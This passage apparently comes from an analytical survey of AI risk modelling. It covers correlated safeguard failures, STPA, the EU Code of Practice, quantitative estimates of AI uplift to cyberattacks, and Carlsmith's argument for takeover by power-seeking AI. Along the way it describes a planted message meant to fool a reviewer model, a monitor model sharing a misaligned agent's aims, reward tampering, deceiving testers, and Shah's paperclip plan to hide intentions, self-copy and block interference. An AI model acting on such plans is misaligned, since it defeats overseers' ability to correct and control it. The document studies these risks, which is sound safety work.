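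Access controls therefore appear on both sides of the knot. The diagram shows them as two barriers, but a model that has got around the company's access controls once may well do so again. Koessler and Schuett warn that bow ties ignore interactions between causes, consequences and controls, such as this one in their own example.

### When safeguards fail together

The event tree's figure of one planted instruction in 1,000 getting through comes from multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.1. That multiplication is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and they can fail together even when no agent is planning around them.

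Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause that defeats all three. Each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time, 1 per cent from the shared cause and 9 per cent from causes of its own. The chance that all three fail is now:

0.01 + (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09) = 0.0107, or about 1.1 per cent

About 11 instructions in 1,000 get through instead of 1. A tester who examined each safeguard separately would measure a failure rate of 10 per cent in both cases and have no sign of the difference. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness soon stops helping:

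| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A fourth safeguard that failed just as often, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the 1.1 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. So it is more important for the fourth safeguard to fail for different reasons than to be especially reliable.

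The company's three safeguards may well fail for the same reasons, because building them all on the same language model is cheap and convenient. Models with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so a disguise that makes a transfer look routine to the agent may also fool the monitor and the reviewer. All three also read text that the attacker can influence. The attacker could add a line to a planted message telling the reviewer that a manager has already approved the transfer. If the underlying model is misaligned, the monitor may have the same aims as the agent it is supposed to watch. Using models from different developers would help, though the benefit may be limited because developers train on much of the same text.

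The company could estimate the shared fraction by running the same attacks against all three safeguards and counting how often they fail on the same ones. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies of this kind. They also explain that a measured rate may not last, because attackers learn from failure. After 100 failed attempts against an AI phishing detector, for example, attackers use what they have learned to design the next one. A calculation that treats every attempt as alike therefore underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. In the company's case, an attacker who discovers the shared weakness can use it every time, so the 1.1 per cent figure no longer applies.

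### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts first describe the system, its boundary and the losses they want to avoid. They then list the states that could lead to those losses and turn each one into a constraint. For an airliner, leaving the designated runway is a dangerous state, so the constraint is that the aircraft must stay on it.

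Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. For each command they look for unsafe control actions, meaning ways that giving the command, withholding it, mistiming it or ending it at the wrong moment could produce a dangerous state. They then work out how each could come about, which produces a list of unsafe actions and possible causes that designers can turn into requirements.

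In the company, a security officer controls the agent and can cut off its access. Several unsafe control actions are possible:

- The officer doesn't cut access during a theft, because the monitor's warnings arrive in a daily summary.
- The officer cuts access while the agent is moving the database for good reasons, and leaves the records on an unprotected temporary server.
- The officer cuts access after the records have gone.
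- The officer restores access before anyone has deleted the planted message.

In the first case, the monitor sends its summary every evening, as designed, and the officer reads it every morning, as instructed. But the theft takes ten minutes, so it can be over before the officer reads the warning. An analyst who drew a fault tree by listing broken parts would probably miss this pathway, even though immediate warnings would close it.

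STPA also covers the people in the system. Koessler and Schuett imagine a researcher who, after many interactions with a model, becomes wrongly convinced that it is conscious, keeps this belief secret, and gives the model internet access to "liberate" it. The researcher is supposed to control the model, but the model has changed the researcher's behaviour, a problem that doesn't arise with boilers.

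The method takes a lot of work, and it doesn't produce a probability, so analysts can't use it to judge whether the late warnings matter more than the early restoration of access. Koessler and Schuett "recommend" bow ties to AI companies but only "encourage" them to use STPA. They don't select fault trees or event trees as methods in their own right, because these reduce the sources of a risk to binary events and linear chains.

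### Frameworks from 2025

All these methods depend on somebody first thinking of the right harm, trigger or dangerous state. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to make that search more systematic. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a sequence of events would damage a reactor core.

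Their assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. For each of these aspects, they look for harms it could contribute to and trace the pathways both forward from the system to society and backward from the harm. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. In the company's case, an assessor who listed the agent's affordances would notice its permission to edit the public web page, and so find the uncovered exit. The search can still miss a harm that depends on something outside the list of aspects.

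The bands replace the failure rates that engineers would use elsewhere. To assess a power grid, an engineer can draw its transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the figures. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a neural network can't easily be broken into components like this, and that its behaviour can change with further training or a new release. They compare it to a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". A measured failure rate for the company's monitor would therefore apply only to the version tested. Bands avoid false precision, but uncertainty builds up along a pathway. If the estimate for each of three steps spans a factor of 10, the product of the three spans a factor of 1,000.

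*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six commonly discussed catastrophic risks. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one example scenario. The flowcharts show where somebody might intervene, but Chin does not include probabilities.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
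| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Model with the relevant capabilities | Release of an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattack | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | An attack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, more conflict between states |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
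| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental damage | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical conflict | A destabilised international environment | Could be any event | War |

The table gives some support to Cowen's complaint. Chin takes the bioweapons and drones from a fictional scenario, and observes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically omit the physical steps and rest on the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome once a superintelligence exists. The attack pathways are much easier to fill in, because Chin can draw on published accounts of how a malicious group would design, produce and release a biological agent.

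Chin doesn't put numbers on the steps, and much of the published measurement isn't tied to any steps. In their December 2025 review, Touzet and colleagues object that developers mostly measure what their models can do, and choose what to quantify based more on which measurements are available than on any causal scenario. A capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. For example, a test of how well the company's agent writes code would not fill in any branch of the event tree, which needs the rate at which the monitor misses a disguised transfer.

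Some researchers want analysts to build the scenario first, because it shows which steps are worth measuring and which probabilities depend on one another. They propose one arrangement in which developers would do the modelling, independent experts would audit it, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance, as Dutch planners did for chemical plants.

Touzet and colleagues also looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. The company could create such a guarantee by limiting its network to 100 records an hour, whatever any AI model decides. This limit would also be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the three AI safeguards. But nobody can yet give a similar guarantee about what the agent will try to do, so Touzet and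 colleagues call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act places additional duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to fulfil them. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security commit themselves, for each systemic risk they identify, to:

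- develop scenarios, in appropriate number and detail;
- model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art, building on those scenarios and on the evidence they have gathered;
- estimate the probability and severity of the harm;
- describe the results of the modelling in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, before they place the model on the market.

The commitments do not prescribe a particular method, such as a fault tree or STPA. The Code, as quoted by Chin, defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise. This corresponds to the second degree of specification, an ordered list of steps. Companies do not have to give their estimates in numbers. They may use a word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix of likelihood and impact, or ranges of percentages and euros.

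The modelling also does not have to determine whether a company releases a model. For the risks the Code specifies, companies must define tiers by a model's capabilities and may add risk estimates. They must take their analysis into account and leave a safety margin, but they can still decide mainly by what the model can do. Touzet and colleagues would instead have regulators judge the modelled risk.

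The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission would start enforcing them a year later. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

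### Harms with no first event

In the last three rows of Chin's table, the "event" column no longer contains a definite event. Displacing human labour would take years, the growing use of carbon-intensive energy is continuous, and almost anything could trigger a war in an unstable world.

Chin bases the pathway for gradual loss of control on a scenario known as gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, companies give more and more work to AI systems because the systems can do it well. People lose their jobs, then the means to pay for basic needs, and finally their influence over how society runs. This harm would be structural and would not require an attack or a malfunction. A company that refused to take part might lose out to its competitors.

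Chin's historical parallel is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost a trillion dollars. Investigators traced the crash to one large sell order and the automated trading that followed. An event tree starting from that order could describe the half hour quite well, but it would leave out the part that resembles gradual disempowerment, which is the years in which automated trading spread through the market and made such a crash possible.

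A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In the threat model that Bales (2025) presents in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, AI will cause several different harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. In this model, the harms will interact to make the total much worse than their sum, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

He suggests that the harms would interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID exhausted Britain's health service. Wealthy people could protect themselves from the damage and so have less reason to prevent it. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what is going wrong.

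These effects can form loops. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation harms the way society functions, which raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more receptive to disinformation. Suppose that the first round does 1 unit of harm and that each later round does a fixed fraction *r* of the harm of the round before. The total is:

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

The loop doubles the original harm if *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the total grows without limit. A tree cannot represent a loop directly, because its branches never return to an earlier point. An analyst who traced the chain once would count only the first round of harm, and the undercount would grow with *r*.

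Trees have other difficulties with harms like these. Their branches record whether something happened, but wages, trust and political influence decline by degrees. Trees also treat safeguards as fixed, whereas in a polycrisis each harm weakens the institutions that should deal with the next one. That weakening is a shared cause of failure on the scale of a society. STPA allows for feedback, but its analysts draw the boundary around the parts of the system their organisation can control, which excludes the world economy.

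A dynamic model would suit the problem better. Economists already measure some of the quantities it would need, including wages and unemployment. But nobody has measured *r*, which summarises how entire societies react. It might even be negative, since, as Bales notes, a dramatic accident could prompt careful regulation and so reduce other harms. He sets such possibilities aside to explore how things could go badly wrong. His argument supports no more than he claims, which is that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study.

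A polycrisis does affect other threat models, however. Bales argues that AI systems would find it easier to seize power in a society that a polycrisis had already weakened, because people would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response. If he is right, an analyst who estimates the chance of a takeover from how well institutions work today will underestimate it.

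## Estimating the added risk from AI-assisted attacks

Attacks by people who use AI are much easier to quantify than a polycrisis. Criminals were breaking into computers long before AI could help them, so analysts have records to start from. They can estimate the yearly harm with and without AI and compare the two. The comparison measures uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm from using an AI system instead of other tools.

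*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate each part for attackers without AI, pick tests that indicate what an AI system can do, estimate each part again for attackers who have such a system, and combine the results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) carried out all six steps for nine kinds of cyberattack.

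### Four factors

For each kind of attack, they multiply four quantities:

Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 10 | 20 | × 2 |
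| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | × 1.2 |
| Expected harm per year | $50 million | $360 million | × 7.2 |

Each factor at most doubles, but the increases multiply, so the expected harm rises sevenfold. The $310 million difference is the marginal risk, the expected harm that AI adds.

Murray and colleagues also calculate two partial figures. Volume uplift is the growth in the number of attempts, here 1.5 × 2 = 3. Efficacy uplift is the growth in the chance of success, here 2. To measure each of the four factors' share of the rise, they compare the logarithms of the increases, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In the example, extra attempts per gang and the higher chance of success each account for about 35 per cent of the rise, new gangs for 21 per cent and greater damage for 9 per cent.

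### From 560 combinations to nine

An attack has an actor, a target and a method. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combining the standard lists of each gives 560 possibilities, too many to model in detail. Murray and colleagues kept attacks that were common in the past and that they expected AI to help with. They dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists sabotaging a power grid.

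Two of the remaining nine involve ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand money. One targets small companies and the other large ones. Two more involve sabotage of small and large electricity networks. The others are invoice fraud by email, data theft using bought passwords, the theft of passwords for sale to other criminals, attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic, and espionage by a leading state against a weapons manufacturer.

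The team broke down the chance of success further because an attack has many stages. They took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. They included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts then estimated the chance of success at each stage, given success at the one before.

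Finer stages are easier to match with a test of AI, and they show defenders where to intervene. But an expert who estimates a broad stage can allow for every route through it without listing them, whereas a detailed breakdown leaves out any route the analyst didn't think of. Splitting a stage also requires data on every part, as the estimates for the ammonia truck's loading arm showed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore recommends leaving a stage whole if there are records of how often it succeeds but not of how it succeeds.

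### A world without AI

The most fully documented scenario is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are gangs of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. They break in, copy confidential files, lock the originals, and threaten to publish the copies.

Nine of the stages can fail. The estimated chance of success is 60 per cent for getting in, 50 per cent for running malicious code, 70 per cent for gaining an administrator's powers and 65 per cent for spreading through the network. The remaining stages are easier, but all nine together succeed only 6.4 per cent of the time. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since only about 30 per cent of victims pay. With ten gangs making 200 attempts each, and the damage rounded down to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

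10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Part of this figure can be checked against actual ransom payments. It implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million. The analytics firm Chainalysis estimated actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but errors in different factors could cancel out, such as too many gangs and too low a success rate.

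The data behind the factors are poor. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. One survey's average ransom was about four times the figure from a company that handles ransomware cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test of whether expert review catches bad numbers. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result suggests that review can catch gross errors, but the test used only one reviewer and one risk model.

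### What a test score implies for a gang

There are no comparable records of AI-assisted attacks, so the team used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench contains tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty. For a given task, they asked experts how likely a gang would be to get into a company's network if it had full use of an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. Repeating the question for harder tasks gives a curve relating test performance to the chance of success. The experts estimated the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage in the same way.

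Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited did this for the ransomware scenario with small victims. Each had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and revised their numbers. This took so much work that the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. It had the model play five specialists, including a network defender and an intelligence analyst, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

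### A hundred thousand possible answers

The researchers combined the experts' estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, because multiplying only their best guesses would hide how unsure they are. Each repetition picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results of 100,000 repetitions form a distribution of expected harm. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves the links between that expert's estimates, since someone who expects many new gangs may also expect them to succeed more often.

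The spread of the distribution represents uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. If 5 per cent of the answers exceed $1 billion, the experts' estimates imply a 5 per cent chance that the average loss is that high, and the loss in a single year could still be much higher. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find rare, enormous losses hard to estimate, and suggest modelling them separately.

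The width of a range also affects the result. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the team used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one expert thinks the most likely number of gangs is 10 but that it could be anywhere from 5 to 65. The mean of that estimate is about 18. A second expert also thinks 10 is most likely but gives a range of 5 to 15, which has a mean of 10. Using the second estimate instead of the first reduces the expected harm by almost half, even though both experts agree on the most likely number.

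### What changed with AI

The team compared the baseline with the best AI performance they knew of in October 2025, which later systems have surpassed, and with a hypothetical system that can reliably solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. The estimates below come from the simulated experts and concern ransomware attacks on small companies.

| Most likely value | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
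|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $700,000 | $760,000 |

The changes are modest, but they compound, as they did in the invented example. Oddly, the more capable system is very slightly less helpful in the third row. The simulated experts sometimes estimated lower uplift for a harder task, although their instructions stated that the AI could do all the easier ones too.

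The AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for invoice fraud, where the simulated experts thought AI would help amateurs write personal messages and collect information about their targets. Apart from that, Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI.

Most of the change in risk came from the number of attackers in some scenarios, and from the chance of success or the damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected fear of the police and lack of infrastructure to limit how often gangs attacked. The attack stages AI helped with most were getting in, running malicious code and the final act of disruption, though this also varied between scenarios.

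The team also looked for signs that AI would let attackers move on to larger victims. They found none for ransomware, where the number of gangs attacking small companies rose but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The evidence for electricity networks was mixed. More attackers targeted large networks, but successful attacks on them increased more slowly than those on small networks.

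Expected harm fell in the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall is an artefact of the ranges they gave, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. As described above, such ranges lower the mean even when nobody believes that AI makes attackers worse.

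A bigger reason to distrust the exact numbers is that eight of the nine results rest on the language model's estimates and may well be too low. In the one scenario that both the human experts and the model estimated, their probabilities were similar, within 6 per cent on average. But the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the calculated increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the experts' estimates as with the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

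### From solving puzzles to robbing companies

The weakest step is the inference from a benchmark to a real attack. Real systems don't solve every task up to some level and none beyond it, but the experts simplified by imagining one that does. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found five flaws. In the team's ranking of 47 tasks, compiled with the help of a language model, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.

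To convert this into one level, the researchers added up the ranks, which gives 113. They then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks total at most 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three harder ones, and was allowed three tries at each task. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and note that missing results for newer systems probably led them to underestimate AI.

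Some stages have no suitable benchmark. For ransom negotiation, the team used Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, and the quality of the encryption may affect whether victims pay. Several of the human experts found it hard to infer anything about bargaining from such tasks. A victim's insurance, backups and company policy probably have more influence on whether it pays.

Technical skill may not be what limits the number of gangs either. Many gangs rent their software from larger criminal groups, and some participants in the expert discussion argued that the hardest part is getting those groups to accept them as partners. One such group had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other participants replied that newcomers could instead use old ransomware whose code is public. If the first argument is right, few new gangs are likely to form even if AI solves every task in both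 benchmarks.

A controlled study that compares people with and without AI would measure uplift more directly, as one randomised trial has done for laboratory work in biology. But such studies are expensive, cover only existing systems, and can't include a state's best hackers. The researchers plan to register predictions before studies of cyber uplift take place. They also predict that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of attacks per gang that both steal and lock data will rise substantially, which security companies could check in their own data. But a rise would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI, because AI keeps improving and crime also changes for other reasons.

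On the scale from the first section, this is a threat model of the third degree, a network with probabilities, and the researchers are trying to reach the fourth. It is also partly causal, because a defender can work out what better backups would do by lowering the chance of the last stage or the cost of recovery. But some causal links are missing. If attacks succeeded less often, gangs would earn less and some would presumably give up, yet the number of gangs in the model would stay the same. The model also leaves out any improvement in defences in response to AI. The researchers made this choice because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, but it makes the estimates too high wherever defenders keep up. They also assume that attackers can get round every safeguard on the AI system.

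### Where developers draw the line

Risk models like these could support limits stated in units of harm. American aviation guidance, for example, requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An equivalent rule for AI might forbid releasing a system if analysts are 90 per cent confident that it would add more than $1 billion a year in damage.

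AI companies instead set thresholds for what a system can do, and attach safeguards to each one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In each case, harm also depends on later steps that the threshold does not cover.

| Threshold | What the AI system can do, in outline | What else has to happen |
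|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Attackers get past the safeguards and choose to attack more, and defenders fail to keep up |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Somebody gives the system such a goal, or it acts without one, and the victims can't contain the damage |
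| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon | They obtain materials, do the practical work, avoid detection and release the agent effectively |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help expert teams to make and use new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | Such a team wants to do this, and a weapon nobody has used before works outside the laboratory |

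The High level mostly concerns the number of attempts and the chance of success. At the Critical level, the AI system does most of the work, so the attackers' skill matters much less and their intentions and access matter more. The CB thresholds refer to both making and using a weapon, but testing whether a system gives correct advice covers only an early part of that process. Aum Shinrikyo fell far short of the mass deaths it wanted, even though it had trained scientists.

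A company that applies strict safeguards at one of these thresholds acts as if the later steps are likely enough to matter. That can be sensible when the possible harm is enormous and the later steps are hard to measure. But a capability is only one input to the risk. If the number of gangs doubled, the expected harm would double, even though the AI system would still be on the same side of its threshold. A company that never estimates the harm also can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

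The four-factor formula is of limited use for the most extreme thresholds, because uplift multiplies a baseline and any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium processing plant, which they assume does not happen today. With no attackers or attempts in the baseline, an analyst would have to justify absolute numbers for a world with AI, not just estimate how much AI changes existing ones. The same is true of a weapon that nobody has yet made and of an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

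## The step-by-step argument for takeover by misaligned AI

No AI system has ever taken control away from humanity, so analysts can't start from a yearly rate and estimate how much a new system would raise it. They have to argue for each step of the pathway and judge how likely it is. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), from which Martin and his co-authors later built their influence diagram.

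### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, business strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

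| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Damage: some systems in use seek power in this way and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
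| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. He asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

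The feasibility premise would be false if progress in AI research stalled or the systems cost too much. Carlsmith took his 65 per cent estimate for it from forecasts that he doesn't defend in the report. The incentives premise relies on planning being useful, because people will pay for systems that can do complicated jobs alone. The incentives would be weak if collections of specialised tools could do the same jobs. Companies have since built many agents, which makes weak incentives less likely, although an agent that fixes software doesn't need to plan about power.

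The Difficulty premise is based on the fact that developers choose systems by how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. The premise would be false if punishing visible power-seeking during training removed most of the tendency to seek power, or if tests exposed dangerous systems so reliably that nobody wanted to use them. Carlsmith expects ordinary tests to expose many problems but is unsure how often a system would deceive its testers without being caught.

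Damage follows if careless companies use risky systems anyway and their competitors join in to avoid falling behind. Smaller accidents might prevent this by alarming people early enough. The damage threshold of $1 trillion equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, so a society could suffer it and still recover. Disempowerment also requires the systems to defeat people's attempts to correct them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear leak, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. The Disempowerment premise would be false if people regained control or kept a lasting share of power.

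The Catastrophe premise is a judgment about the outcome, not a claim about causes. It would be false if the systems went on to create a good future, and Carlsmith later described it as largely a question of ethics. The Difficulty premise compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, so it isn't an event either. The list therefore mixes steps in a causal pathway with other premises, and it omits some events, such as a system acquiring its goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) fills in part of the pathway with separate claims that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, that some will develop misaligned goals, and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them.

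### How training could produce a system that seeks power

Researchers have proposed two main ways for a system to acquire a goal that nobody intended. In the first, specification gaming, the system achieves what its developers measured instead of what they meant. Suppose they want it to keep a room at 20 degrees and reward it based on a thermometer's reading. Heating the room and tampering with the thermometer would then earn the same reward. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises a paper by Cohen and colleagues, who argue that an advanced system would probably run experiments to find out whether its reward depends on the temperature or the reading, and then tamper with the thermometer.

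In goal misgeneralisation, the developers reward the right behaviour, but the system learns a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in training. For example, a delivery robot might be trained only in buildings where the parcel room has a green door. It may have learned to find parcel rooms or to find green doors, and a perfect training record is consistent with both. In a new building with a green door on the broom cupboard, it could navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The robot needed training in more varied buildings rather than a better reward, because the reward was already correct.

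A robot with a wrong goal, such as a preference for green doors, may be only a nuisance. The goal becomes dangerous through instrumental power-seeking, in which a system pursues power because power helps it achieve its other goals. In his contribution to *Threat Model Literature Review*, Shah imagines a program that lists possible plans, predicts their results, and carries out the one that yields the most paperclips. One plan is to print a meaningless word forever, which yields none. Another is to order a million paperclips with the designer's money, after which the designer switches the program off. The program chooses a third plan, which is to behave well while secretly looking for a security flaw, copy itself to other computers, stop people from interfering, and then make paperclips on a vast scale.

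No real system could examine every plan, so Shah claims only that training will produce an approximation of this program. A key uncertainty is how close the approximation would be. The review also objects that the third plan is much more complicated than the others and so less likely to be on the list, though some dangerous plans may be simpler to describe. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power helps with most goals, but Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes what their theorems establish.

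These mechanisms can reinforce one another. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AI systems trained like today's could learn to deceive to get more reward, acquire goals that extend beyond their training, and seek power to pursue those goals. On this account, training on many tasks strengthens whatever earns reward across all of them, which includes honesty but also sounding persuasive and gathering resources. Developers can correct unwanted habits while they can see them. But once a system can tell what its supervisors are checking for, it can hide those habits, and training may then reward it for hiding them.

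### Where published accounts agree and differ

DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* compares ten threat models. In eight of them, including Carlsmith's, misaligned power-seeking leads to catastrophe. Five of the eight involve both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, two involve only goal misgeneralisation, and one involves only specification gaming. Their agreement is weaker evidence than that of eight independent models would be, because many of the writers developed their ideas in conversation with one another. All eight would also be weakened if power-seeking turned out to be rare in capable systems.

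Writers disagree more about how the goals form. Ajeya Cotra assumes that companies race to build powerful AI, that training on human feedback can produce it, and that the companies take only obvious precautions. The reviewers find her case strong under these assumptions, which they call pessimistic but not implausible. They praise her for stating the assumptions clearly, because a reader who rejects her conclusion can see which ones to dispute.

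Nate Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields and the methods that controlled its goals fail. The reviewers object that he relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution, and in 2022 they saw little evidence of such jumps in machine learning.

Evan Hubinger compares training to God trying to produce people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he cares about obeying scripture, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to avoid hell. All three behave well, so a developer couldn't tell systems like them apart by behaviour. Hubinger thinks training is most likely to produce a system like Pascal, because turning a system's existing goal into a long-term one takes a smaller change than giving it exactly the right goal. The reviewers reply that he assumes the system is already highly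 competent before it understands that it is in training.

The two remaining threat models don't need a system that seeks power. In Paul Christiano's, as the reviewers interpret it, AI becomes so good at pursuing easily measured goals that human values gradually stop shaping society. In Andrew Critch's, companies automate one kind of job after another until they mostly trade with each other, and they eventually use up resources that people need to survive. It makes no difference which company starts. Fixing or closing one would achieve little because a competitor would take its place. A remedy would have to change the competition itself. This resembles the gradual disempowerment described earlier.

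The reviewers doubt that people would fail to correct Christiano's systems if nothing were working to stop them. Similarly, commenters on Critch's story thought it would no longer end in extinction if each system did what its owner wanted. Critch replied that cooperation is also necessary.

### Grace's objections to the premises

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in a general argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, pieced that argument together from conversations and reading. It isn't identical to Carlsmith's, so some of her objections affect his premises more than others.

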